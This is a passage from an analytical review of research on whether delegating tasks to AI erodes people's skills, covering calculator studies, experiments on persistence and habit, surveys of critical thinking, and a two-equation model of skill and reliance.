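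#### Calculators and other cases where help did no harm

Research on calculators, the obvious precedent, is fairly reassuring. Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics. Students' skills improved when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not held back students' mathematical skills. An earlier review by Hembree and Dessart (1986) was also mostly positive, with the exception that sustained use seemed to hinder basic skills among average fourth graders (about nine or ten years old).

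Calculators are an imperfect comparison for AI. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply by what, which is often the hard part of a word problem, whereas a chatbot will take the whole problem and return an answer with an explanation. A chatbot may be more like a calculator in a lesson on long division, where the calculator does exactly what the student is supposed to be learning. The fourth-grade exception would fit this view, since arithmetic itself is still much of what children that age are learning.

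Some people have also worked better unaided after using AI. In a call centre that Yao cites, workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before getting it, though more time in the job may explain part of this. Chess players who trained with computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, with most of the gain going to weaker players, but the computer replaced only the opponent, and players still had to find their own moves. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed it better than those trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, so the difference could easily be due to who was in which group.

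A three-month experiment with patent lawyers (Autor et al., 2026) may be the most informative case, because it had a control group and tested the lawyers without AI afterwards. Yao reports that senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group on the unaided task. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better than the control group on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers concluded that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A minority of users could therefore be in a feedback loop even when the average effect is near zero.

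### Trying less hard

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through fraction or reading problems, and about half of them had an AI assistant preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip problems and knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping meant that they had decided not to try.

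| Trial | People analysed | Solved, never had AI | Solved, had AI before | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The large gap in the first trial is misleading. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass by copying answers. They therefore dropped 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, which left more people who were weak at maths in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened participants with a test taken without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

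These trials probably measured a mixture of reduced effort and missed practice. They did not measure the loss of an old skill, because people don't forget how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour. The AI group could ask for answers, while the others had to work through a dozen problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake. The table allows a rough split, because each unsolved problem was either skipped or answered incorrectly. Extra skipping makes up about half of the gap in each trial: 9 of 17 points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13. The rest is wrong answers, which could come from missed practice or careless work.

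How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the control group, which never had AI. Those who had AI but didn't use it solved 89%, although they had worked without help just as the control group had. This is most likely because people who ignore an AI that could do their work are unusually able or keen. The same kind of selection could explain part of the difference between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

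Participants also received the same pay however well they did, so they lost no money by giving up, whereas an employee who skipped one task in ten would be reprimanded. The researchers tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They also did not offer the AI again to see whether people who had used it were now quicker to choose it.

To look for reduced engagement in the brain, Kosmyna and her colleagues had 54 adults write essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, either with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. The chatbot group remembered less of what they had just written and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions during the task, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). In a final session, 18 volunteers switched conditions, and the former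 chatbot users still showed weaker connectivity when they wrote unaided, according to PsyPost's *The scientist who predicted AI psychosis has issued another dire warning*.

That final session is the closest the study came to testing a lasting effect, but it involved only part of an already small group. Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret, because someone who cares less about an essay or finds the task easy might show it too. Failing to remember sentences a chatbot wrote is hardly surprising.

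### General capacities

None of the experiments so far tested whether using AI weakens working memory, attention or reasoning in general. Gerlich's survey of critical thinking comes closer, but it found only an association with AI use.

Cash and colleagues think these capacities may not decline with less practice, because training hardly improves them. A review they cite concluded that the limited effects of training come mainly from people using their mental resources more efficiently, and that the amount of those resources changes little.

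The argument has a gap, because an ability that is hard to improve may still be possible to damage. If an adult's working memory is near its ceiling, it would be hard to raise but could still decline substantially. Schooling complicates the argument further, since Cash and colleagues accept that it is associated with modest gains in basic abilities. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), whose review they cite, estimated the gain at roughly one to five IQ points per extra year of education. A child who hands over most of her schoolwork to AI might miss some of that benefit. Cash and colleagues leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have such an effect.

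The loop's effects depend on how many skills decline. In the lower-edge formula, *h* is a person's skill at a particular kind of task. If only her skill at writing emails declines, she will start delegating shorter emails, but her threshold for delegating budgets or travel plans will stay the same. She could eventually stop writing her own emails, much as most people no longer do long division. If her reasoning declined, *h* would fall for almost every kind of task. She would delegate more of all of them and become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

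The evidence fits a separate feedback loop for each skill much better than a single loop for thinking in general. But one AI system can take over writing, arithmetic, planning and programming for the same person, so these separate loops could together leave her dependent on AI for most of her work, even if her working memory did not decline.

### How fast skills fade and how fast they return

Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. People had lost almost nothing right after training, but after more than a year without practice they performed on average about 1.4 standard deviations worse. Performance declined more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed, and more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Similarly, Casner's pilots could still handle the aircraft but had trouble working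 out where they were.

These figures don't apply directly to delegation. The people in the review had stopped practising altogether, while someone who hands over half of her emails still writes the other half. Many of the people reviewed had also learned their skill recently. Cash and colleagues list as an open question how far initial mastery protects people from decay caused by offloading. If it protects them well, a new graduate could lose much more ability than someone who has written reports for twenty years.

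People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of syllables, waiting until he could no longer recite them, and finding that he needed less time to learn them again. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork (1992) built a theory of disuse around the same fact. They distinguish how well someone has learned something from how easily they can recall it at a given moment. Disuse makes recall harder, but the learning remains, so a short period of practice can restore much of the lost ability.

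An unaided test taken after a long break may exaggerate how much skill a person has lost. Suppose a writer's first unaided letter in a year suggests that her skill has dropped to 80% of its earlier level. If she is back at 95% by the fifth letter, most of what she had lost was ease of recall. A researcher could check this easily by giving people several tests in a row without AI and recording how quickly they improve.

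Someone who never learned to write letters has no earlier learning to recover. This is one reason to worry more about students than about professionals. Another is that the experiments show failure to learn much more clearly than they show loss of skill. Many of the people most at risk may start with little skill and never gain it, which is a problem for the simplest version of the loop, where everyone starts with full skill and loses it.

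### Whether easy tasks keep hard skills alive

Eliav's loop starts with trivial tasks, such as writing a two-sentence email. If practising these doesn't help anyone write a difficult letter, people lose little by delegating them to AI.

Losing practice at easy tasks may also make people worse at hard ones, because hard tasks often contain easy ones. Liu and colleagues' harder fraction problems look like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10), which takes a subtraction, an addition and a multiplication, each simple by itself. Suppose a student gets each step right 95% of the time and her mistakes are independent. She then solves the whole problem 86% of the time (0.95³). If lack of practice lowers her accuracy on each step to 90%, she solves it only 73% of the time (0.90³), so a 5-point drop on each step becomes a 13-point drop on the whole problem. A student who has to think about how to subtract fractions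 also has less attention left for deciding what to do next.

This argument is strongest for learners. Someone who has already done thousands of subtractions gains almost nothing from the next one, and her accuracy may stay at 95% for years without practice. Ericsson and colleagues (1993) argued that people reach a high level through demanding practice aimed at their weaknesses, and that routine experience does little by itself. On that view, a skilled writer who delegates her routine replies and spends the time on a difficult letter could improve. Delegating the difficult letter would harm her skill, and it becomes more tempting as AI becomes able to do harder tasks.

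Easy tasks may also matter because they are frequent. Someone who writes one difficult letter a month and ten short replies a day could go weeks without composing a sentence if she delegated the replies. Liu and colleagues' trials don't show whether writing the replies maintains any of the skill she needs for the letter, because participants had the AI for both easy and hard problems. A direct test would randomly assign people to delegate only their easy tasks for several months, then give them hard ones to do alone.

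## Whether weaker ability leads to more delegation

Imagine a woman who has used AI for her letters for a year. She now writes worse letters unaided, and she hands over twice as many emails as before. Eliav's loop needs her weaker writing to be part of the reason for the extra emails. It may not be, because past AI use could lead to more of it by at least three routes:

- In the skill route, she has become slower or worse at writing, so an email costs her more time to do alone. The *h* in the lower-edge formula has fallen.
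- In the confidence route, she trusts her own writing less, whether or not it has got worse.
- In the habit route, she reaches for the AI automatically. She could write the email as well as ever, but it doesn't occur to her to try.

Only the skill route matches the loop Eliav describes. All three routes could produce the same usage record, but they need different remedies. Practice would help if she has lost skill. If she has lost confidence, she may only need to find out that her unaided emails are still good. If the cause is habit, hiding the AI button might work better than either of these.

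Heydari (2026) argues in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that two claims need separate evidence. The first is that past AI use changed a person, and the second is that this change alters which way of working suits her best later. Studies of lost skill support only the first claim.

### What surveys can show

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) propose a "cognitive debt cycle", closely resembling Eliav's loop, in which students delegate their thinking, become less able to work alone, and so need AI more. They surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities in spring 2025. The students rated how much they trusted generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and how much they reflected on their own understanding, wanted to know why things work, and thought critically.

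The researchers then fitted a structural equation model. They decided which variables influence which, and software estimated the strength of each link. A student whose trust was one standard deviation higher used AI about 0.64 standard deviations more. Each extra standard deviation of use went with 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need for understanding.

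The model does not test whether weaker thinking leads to more AI use, because it includes no path in that direction. It also includes no measure of ability. A student who says she seldom reflects on her coursework may still be able to do so. The numbers also call for some caution, since the confidence interval for one indirect effect (−0.54 to −0.45) does not contain its point estimate (−0.39).

Choudhuri and colleagues modelled AI use as affecting reflection, but they could also have modelled reflection as affecting AI use. They surveyed students only once, so their data can't show which came first. A good statistical fit doesn't settle the direction either, because models with opposite directions can fit the same data equally well. Students who never enjoyed reflecting may have welcomed AI more eagerly. Or an overloaded timetable may leave some students with little time to reflect and good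 reason to use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues accept that they can report only associations.

Other causes are plausible. In their review of digital technology, Žnidarič and colleagues note that people's socioeconomic status and surroundings often influence both how much technology they use and how well they do on cognitive tests.

Gerlich's correlation between heavier AI use and weaker critical thinking has the same limitation. Weaker critical thinking could lead people to use AI more, as the feedback loop requires, or AI use could weaken critical thinking, but the correlation proves neither. Age could also explain part of it, since younger people may use AI more and have had less education. PsyPost reports that younger people seemed particularly susceptible.

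A larger survey seems to support the confidence route. Sarah Baldeo asked 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada to complete ten simulated work tasks with AI. According to Business News This Week, 58% agreed afterwards that the AI "did most of the thinking", and these people reported less confidence in their own reasoning. Those who changed or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence. Even if these findings are accurate, they could mean that confident people are more willing to overrule an AI.

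The study's results are in doubt. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reports that the journal opened an investigation after researchers at the University of Bern wrote that the results "appear to be mathematically impossible". The paper also cited an article that does not exist. Baldeo has supplied a different reference and blamed a faulty chart on a rendering error. Unless the investigation clears the paper, its results from 1,923 participants don't count as evidence.

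### What people choose after using AI

Researchers can avoid the problem of causal direction by randomly assigning some people to use AI first and then letting everyone choose whether to use it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* with 592 American adults recruited online. Some participants did two short tasks with a chatbot, others did two without it, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then received two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. The easy tasks in the research included adding 27 and 56 and writing a one-sentence review of a water bottle.

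People who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had just worked alone. The difference appeared whether their first tasks had been easy or hard. Those who had done two tasks alone then used AI about as often as the control group, so the gap came from AI use encouraging more AI use rather than from unaided work discouraging it.

Lost skill cannot explain this result, because people don't forget how to add within a few minutes, but a change of belief might. Participants who had started with AI were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer. However, the researchers asked about speed after participants had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice. Others may have chosen the chatbot because they now knew how it worked, and Yu and colleagues accept that inertia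 could be responsible.

They had found in an earlier, separate study of 1,601 people that beliefs about speed can be badly wrong. On average, participants predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds on a task, but it saved 7.5. Participants judged their own unaided speed fairly accurately but greatly underestimated how long using AI would take, and they spent most of that time writing the prompt. On the easy tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower.

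That error is large compared with any plausible loss of skill. The average task took 93.7 seconds unaided and 86.2 seconds with AI. AI would save 55.7 seconds only if the unaided time rose to about 142 seconds, which would require a person's skill to fall to 66% of its earlier level. Someone who believes AI saves 55.7 seconds therefore decides whether to use it as if she had lost about a third of her skill.

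Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI strengthens the belief that it saves time, and that belief encourages more use. This loop would also reinforce itself, but it doesn't require anyone to lose ability. How long the effect lasts is unknown, because participants made their choice immediately after the first tasks. They also had little at stake, and the researchers counted a single prompt as AI use, even if the person was only curious or checking an answer.

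Psychologists found the same thing with search engines. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016) describes an experiment in which Benjamin Storm and colleagues told one group to answer questions from memory and another to look the answers up online. Both groups then got easier questions and could choose either memory or the internet. Those who had used the internet before were more likely to use it again, even when they had to get off a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch.

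Medical Xpress (2016) notes that the internet group had answered more accurately, so some of them may have reasonably concluded that looking things up worked better. But that doesn't fully explain why people would get up to use a slow iPod for questions they could easily answer from memory.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that past use also affects whether people choose AI for comfort. It examined short empathic messages from humans and AI, and people who had interacted with AI became more likely to choose it next time, whatever they had preferred at first. Receiving a kind message doesn't obviously involve a skill that people could lose, so weaker ability may not explain this effect.

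Together, these experiments make the habit route, or something close to it, the best supported of the three over short periods. It is still unclear whether lost ability also increases delegation, because Yu and colleagues measured later choices without measuring skill, and Liu and colleagues measured unaided performance but not later choices.

### Confidence

Evidence that people rely on automation when they doubt themselves goes back to the 1990s. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. The operators generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than themselves, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. Most of Bainbridge's operators didn't have this choice, so Lee and Moray's are a better comparison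 for someone deciding whether to write an email themselves or have AI do it.

Confidence can affect delegation separately from ability. In *Confidence Guides Spontaneous Cognitive Offloading*, Boldt and Gilbert (2019) gave people a memory task in which they could set themselves reminders. People set more reminders when they were less confident in their memory, regardless of how good it was. This is much better evidence that low confidence leads to delegation than that weak ability does, but it doesn't show that setting reminders had lowered anyone's confidence.

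Research on satellite navigation is less consistent. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower, but did no worse on tests of navigation. The researchers suggest that people may choose to use GPS because of their confidence rather than their ability. However, *How is GPS used?* summarises several studies in which people who depended more on GPS did worse on tests of mental rotation or of learning the layout of a new place. Either using GPS had reduced how much they practised, or they had needed it more to begin with.

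Some of the link between low confidence and GPS dependence comes from how questionnaires measure dependence. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* describes a widely used scale that measures dependence partly by asking whether people feel anxious when driving without GPS and tend to get lost. Answering yes signals low confidence, but it also raises the driver's dependence score.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, found that heavier users' reliance on GPS did not come from feeling that they had a poor sense of direction. They took this as a sign that GPS use had harmed spatial memory, rather than that poor navigators had chosen GPS. The finding strengthens the case that reliance weakens ability, but it offers no sign of the loop's other step, in which people who doubt their ability rely on GPS more.

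With AI, it isn't clear that confidence falls. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the tempting wrong answer about half the time. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it.

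According to PsyPost, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues similarly found that people who used AI on logic tests scored higher but overestimated how well they had done. Both studies measured how people judged work they did with AI available, not how they would judge their ability without it. People who credit themselves with the AI's good answers may feel better able to work alone and delegate less, while people who credit the AI may delegate more. In Hümmer and colleagues' small survey, confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell while AI use rose, which is compatible with the second reaction.

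### Whether weaker people might delegate less

A good objection to the skill route is that delegating well may require the skill a person has lost, because she has to explain what she wants and recognise whether she got it. A programmer who no longer understands her own code may struggle to describe the bug or tell whether the AI has fixed it. She might then delegate less as her skill declines, which would slow the loop.

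The lower-edge formula shows when this could happen. Suppose a writer's skill drops to 0.8, so that writing takes her 1.25 times as long but checking takes 1.56 times as long. With the early AI from the earlier example (2 minutes of friction and a checking cost of 0.5), her lower edge rises from 4 minutes to about 4.3, so she keeps slightly more tasks for herself. With the better AI (1 minute and 0.2), the edge still falls, from 1.25 minutes to about 1.07, because checking is now a small part of the time that delegating takes. On these invented numbers, the objection holds only for the AI that needs a lot of checking.

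Having to explain a task is unlikely to stop anyone from delegating it when the task is simple. In Yu and colleagues' research, participants copied and pasted 41% of their prompts from the instructions. People don't need to write well to ask for a polite way to decline a meeting. Explaining probably matters more for a large programming job, where the user has to decide what the program should do.

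Judging the answer is a more serious obstacle, but errors only deter people who notice them. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. In a third experiment, the researchers added payment for right answers and feedback after every question, but these did not eliminate the pattern.

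They also gave everyone a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people who scored higher were much less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, which fits the objection. The relationship did not reliably reappear in the second experiment, which had 485 people.

People's scores had little to do with whether they opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, a score one standard deviation higher went with 30% lower odds of using it, but the confidence interval ran from 52% lower to 2% higher. In the second, there was no detectable relationship. Shaw and Nave's results therefore don't support the idea that weaker reasoners delegate less, and give only weak evidence that they delegate more, as the loop requires. Trust in AI predicted its use in both experiments. People who enjoy thinking hard used it less in the first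 experiment, and there was a weaker, statistically uncertain tendency in the same direction in the second. Cash and colleagues list how such dispositions affect offloading, and how offloading affects them, among the open questions.

These questions may be a poor test of the skill route, because they seem easier than they are. Someone who immediately thinks of 10 cents has no reason to feel that she needs help, so low ability may not make the task feel harder. It is easier to notice a clumsy email or an unfinished piece of code. The comparison is also between people with different abilities, while the loop concerns one person who gets worse at something she used to do well. Remembering how quickly she once did it could make her more likely to delegate it, or more determined to practise.

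Skill at using AI is separate from skill at the task itself, and it seems to increase delegation. Choudhuri and colleagues found that students who were more confident with technology used AI slightly more, and those who were comfortable taking risks with it used AI considerably more. A person who delegates her letters practises using AI instead of writing, so she could become a more capable AI user as she becomes a weaker writer. Both changes would give her a reason to keep delegating.

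## A two-equation model of skill and reliance

Even if weaker ability leads people to delegate more, the loop may not increase delegation much. The size of the increase depends on the loop gain, which is how much further delegation one unit of delegation causes after one trip round the loop.

### Loop gain

Write *D* for a person's delegation share, the fraction of her tasks that AI does. Suppose each unit of delegation costs her *a* units of skill, and each unit of lost skill adds *b* units of delegation:

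*skill = 1 − aD*

*D = d₀ + b(1 − skill)*

Here *d₀* is the share she would delegate at full skill, simply because AI is convenient. Putting the first line into the second gives

*D = d₀ / (1 − ab)*

The product *ab* is the loop gain. Take someone who would delegate 5% of her tasks at full skill. If the gain is 0.2, the skill she loses adds 1 percentage point, the further skill she loses because of that adds another 0.2, and the total settles at 6.25%, which is 25% more than without the loop. If the gain is 0.9, she ends up delegating 50%, ten times as much as without the loop. If she had started from 20% with the same gain, the formula would give 200%, so she would delegate everything.

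The loop runs away only if the gain is 1 or more. Each round then adds at least as much as the one before, until the loop reaches the limit.

Strong loops also take longer to reach their full effect. After two trips round the loop, 96% of the eventual extra delegation has occurred if the gain is 0.2, but only 19% if the gain is 0.9. If each trip takes a year because skill fades slowly, a two-year study would miss most of a strong loop's effect.

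The formula assumes that *a* and *b* are the same at every level of skill. If the gain is above 1 at some levels and below 1 at others, two people with the same AI can end up with very different skill and reliance. To see how, we need a model in which skill and delegation both change over time.

### The two equations

*The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models skill and reliance with two equations. The work is purely theoretical and uses no data from real users. In the model, a person repeatedly faces the same kind of task, does it herself or delegates it to an AI, and gets feedback on the result. Her skill *s* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work, and *p* is the share of tasks she delegates. The AI has a fixed skill *A* on the same scale. The error is (1 − *s*)² when she does the task and (1 − *A*)² when the AI does it, so a person with a skill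 of 0.7 has an error of 0.09 and an AI with a skill of 0.8 has an error of 0.04.

With a prime for the rate of change over time, the equations are

*s′ = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]*

*p′ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]*

In the skill equation, the term (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) is what she learns from practice. It is large when she does most tasks herself and still has a lot to learn. The term Δ*ps* is what she loses through disuse. It grows with the share of tasks she delegates and with her current skill. The constant Δ sets how fast skill fades without practice, compared with how fast practice builds it.

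In the delegation equation, the bracket is her own error minus the AI's, so she delegates more when the AI does better work than her and less when it does worse. The constant κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors *s*(1 − *s*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep both quantities between 0 and 1 and make them change more slowly near either limit. They also mean that, in the model, someone who has never delegated never starts.

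The loop-gain formula assigns a definite amount of delegation to each level of skill. In this model, the quality gap instead sets how fast delegation changes. A person who is slightly worse than the AI delegates a little more each month for as long as she stays worse, so she can't settle into delegating, say, a third of her work. Most of the dramatic results come from this modelling choice.

### One stable state or two

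Suppose first that *p* can't change, perhaps because an employer fixes which tasks go to the AI. Skill then settles where learning and loss balance:

*s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)*

With Δ = 2, a person who delegates 5% of her tasks settles at a skill of 0.90, one who delegates 20% at 0.67, and one who delegates half at 0.33. Delegation still lowers skill, but each level of delegation has only one stable skill level, which she reaches whatever her starting skill. If her employer cuts her delegation from half to 5%, her skill rises to 0.90, so she isn't trapped at the lower level.

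*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI assistance replaces the effort that builds skill. More assistance shifts the whole long-run distribution of skill downwards. However, the amount of assistance is set outside the model, so losing skill does not lead people to use more of it.

Huang and Vishnoi's main results appear once *p* can respond to skill. They prove four theorems.

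In the model, skill and delegation stop changing at certain combinations of the two. Two of these are stable: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A skilled person who delegates a little sees that the AI does worse work than she does and stops delegating. An unskilled person who delegates nearly everything sees that the AI does better work than she does, and she gets too little practice to change this. Two others, no skill with no delegation and full skill with full delegation, are unstable.

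The fifth is a saddle, a balance point that people approach from some directions and leave in others. Delegation stands still only when the person is exactly as good as the AI, so the saddle must lie at *s* = *A*. Skill stands still there only if the delegation share is

*p = (1 − A) / (1 − A + ΔA)*

If her skill drops slightly below *A*, she delegates more, which lowers her skill further. If it rises slightly above *A*, she delegates less and improves.

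The second theorem describes a single tipping boundary that determines where people end up. It runs through the saddle, from no skill and no delegation at one corner to full skill and full delegation at the other. People whose delegation is above the boundary for their skill level end up fully reliant, and those below it end up fully skilled. The boundary rises with skill, so experts can delegate more than beginners without ending up fully reliant. In Huang and Vishnoi's standard example (*A* = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), a beginner with a skill of 0.2 will end up fully reliant if she delegates more than about 7% of her tasks.

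The proof compares two people who use the same AI and differ only in that one starts with less skill, more delegation, or both. At every later time, that person has no more skill than the other and delegates at least as much. So if one starting point leads to reliance, every starting point with less skill, more delegation, or both does too, and a boundary separates these from the starting points that lead to the other outcome. Huang and Vishnoi also show that skill and delegation can't cycle forever, so everyone ends up at one of the two outcomes except people who start exactly on the boundary.

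According to the third theorem, better AI lowers the boundary at every level of skill. A higher *A* increases delegation directly and reduces skill through lost practice, so anyone who ends up reliant on a weaker AI would also end up reliant on a stronger one. As *A* approaches 1, the boundary falls to zero, so anyone who delegates at all and is not already perfect would become reliant on a good enough AI.

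The fourth theorem compares the quality of work with and without AI. Someone who starts out worse than the AI can do better work at first by delegating, but after some finite time she does worse than if she had never used it. An identical person without AI keeps improving and eventually passes *A*. From then on, the AI user's mixture of her own work and the AI's is worse than the unaided person's work, because the unaided person has practised more than the user and has overtaken the AI.

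People on the safe side of the boundary lag behind the unaided person, but the gap shrinks to zero as both approach perfect work. On the reliant side, the gap approaches (1 − *A*)², which is 0.25 for an AI at 0.5 but only 0.0025 for one at 0.95. Better AI therefore leaves each reliant person with a smaller gap in the quality of their work, but it makes more people reliant, and their ability to work without AI is just as poor as it would be with a weaker one.

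### One person, two AI systems

Suppose a person with skill *s* = 0.7 delegates a fifth of her tasks (*p* = 0.2), with Δ = 2. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the saddle lies at *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.33. The boundary passes through the saddle and rises with skill, so at *s* = 0.7 it must be at least 0.33. She is below it, on the safe side.

If the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle lies at *s* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.11. At *s* = 0.7 the boundary can be no higher than *p* = 0.11, so with the same habits she is on the reliant side.

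Solving the equations step by step with κ = 3 shows what happens to her. The time units are arbitrary.

| Time | Skill, AI at 0.5 | Delegation, AI at 0.5 | Skill, AI at 0.8 | Delegation, AI at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.87 | under 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

Her skill falls at first in both cases, because someone with a skill of 0.7 who delegates a fifth of her tasks loses slightly more than she learns. With the weaker AI, she soon delegates less and recovers. With the stronger one, she loses only 0.03 in the first two units of time but 0.20 between the sixth and the eighth. A short study could easily miss the difference between the two cases, or mistake the early decline with the weaker AI for the start of a collapse.

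The stronger AI does help her at first. Her average error starts at 0.08, compared with 0.09 if she did everything herself. By time 8 it has fallen to 0.07, but without AI her skill would have reached 0.90 and her error would have fallen to 0.01.

Better AI can also prolong how long delegating helps. Huang and Vishnoi model a beginner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks. She never benefits if the AI's skill is 0.4 or below. As the AI improves, the point at which she falls behind for good comes later, and it jumps from roughly 1.5 to 4.0 time units when the AI's skill reaches about 0.78. A student could finish a course while the AI was still improving her marks.

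A higher κ (faster adjustment) lowers the boundary for people who are worse than the AI, because they pick up the habit before practice has had time to work. It raises the boundary for people who are better than the AI, because they drop the habit sooner. A higher Δ (faster fading) lowers the boundary for everyone.

Since the boundary rises with skill, the model also implies that the order of events matters. Someone who practises first and gets AI later may stay safe where a beginner with the same AI would not. Huang and Vishnoi find support for this in Kosmyna's essay study, where people who first wrote unaided quoted their essays more accurately than those who started with a chatbot. But that comparison relies on the study's small final session, and being able to quote an essay doesn't show that someone can write one.

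### Changing the model's details

Huang and Vishnoi vary several features of the model to see whether the two outcomes still occur. They derive some results exactly but rely partly on simulations for others, such as those for AI whose quality depends on the user.

Real AI does some tasks very well and fails badly at others. In the model, such a system is equivalent to a steady one with the same average squared error. An AI that performs perfectly nine times out of ten and at a skill of 0.2 the tenth time has an average skill of 0.92, but it affects delegation like a steady AI with a skill of about 0.75. Unevenness therefore protects people somewhat, provided they notice the failures. Random noise in how people judge the AI makes the outcome uncertain near the boundary but doesn't remove the two end states.

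If people misjudge the AI's skill, their belief about it replaces *A* in the delegation equation, and the true *A* has no influence on whether they become reliant. If the person in the example is given an AI at 0.5 but believes it is at 0.8, she becomes reliant. She ends with an error of 0.25 but thinks it is 0.04.

It seems unlikely that she would never find out. In an earlier version of the paper, people's judgements moved closer to the AI's true quality as they delegated more, which is more realistic if someone gives them feedback, though they may not get any. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a single decision in which a worker can do a task, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who checks poorly can make a choice that is reasonable for her but lowers the quality her employer gets. The two-equation model leaves out checking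 because an outside evaluator always marks the work.

**Learning from the AI's output.** A person may pick up something by reading what the AI wrote. Huang and Vishnoi add a pull towards the AI's skill, with a strength β, whenever she delegates. A fully reliant person then settles at

*s = βA / (β + Δ)*

instead of at zero. With *A* = 0.8 and Δ = 2, that is 0.27 for β = 1 and 0.53 for β = 4. She never reaches the AI's own level as long as unused skill fades. The saddle also stays where it was, so learning from the AI makes reliance less damaging without abolishing it. If β is larger than 1/*A*, a complete beginner even learns faster by reading the AI's work than by practising, though she stalls if she never moves on to doing tasks herself. For someone already better than the AI, the same pull works in the wrong direction and drags her down towards its level.

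**Improving AI.** When *A* rises over time, the boundary falls, and a person who was safe under last year's AI can end up on the wrong side without changing her habits. Whether she does depends on how fast she learns relative to how fast the AI improves. In Huang and Vishnoi's version, the AI approaches perfection exponentially, while a person's learning slows as she gets better. Taken literally, this means that the AI eventually overtakes everyone, and anyone who still delegates even a few tasks becomes reliant in the end, although this may take far longer than a career.

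Someone who writes well can also give an AI better instructions and revise its drafts. Huang and Vishnoi model this by making the AI's effective skill a weighted average of its own skill and the user's. With equal weights, an AI with a skill of 0.8 has an effective skill of 0.6 when the user's skill is 0.4. The difference between her error and the AI's then falls from 0.32 to 0.20, so she has less reason to delegate more. The weighted average represents the objection that delegating well requires the skill a person has lost. In the model, this requirement slows the loop but does not stop it, because the AI is still better than she is.

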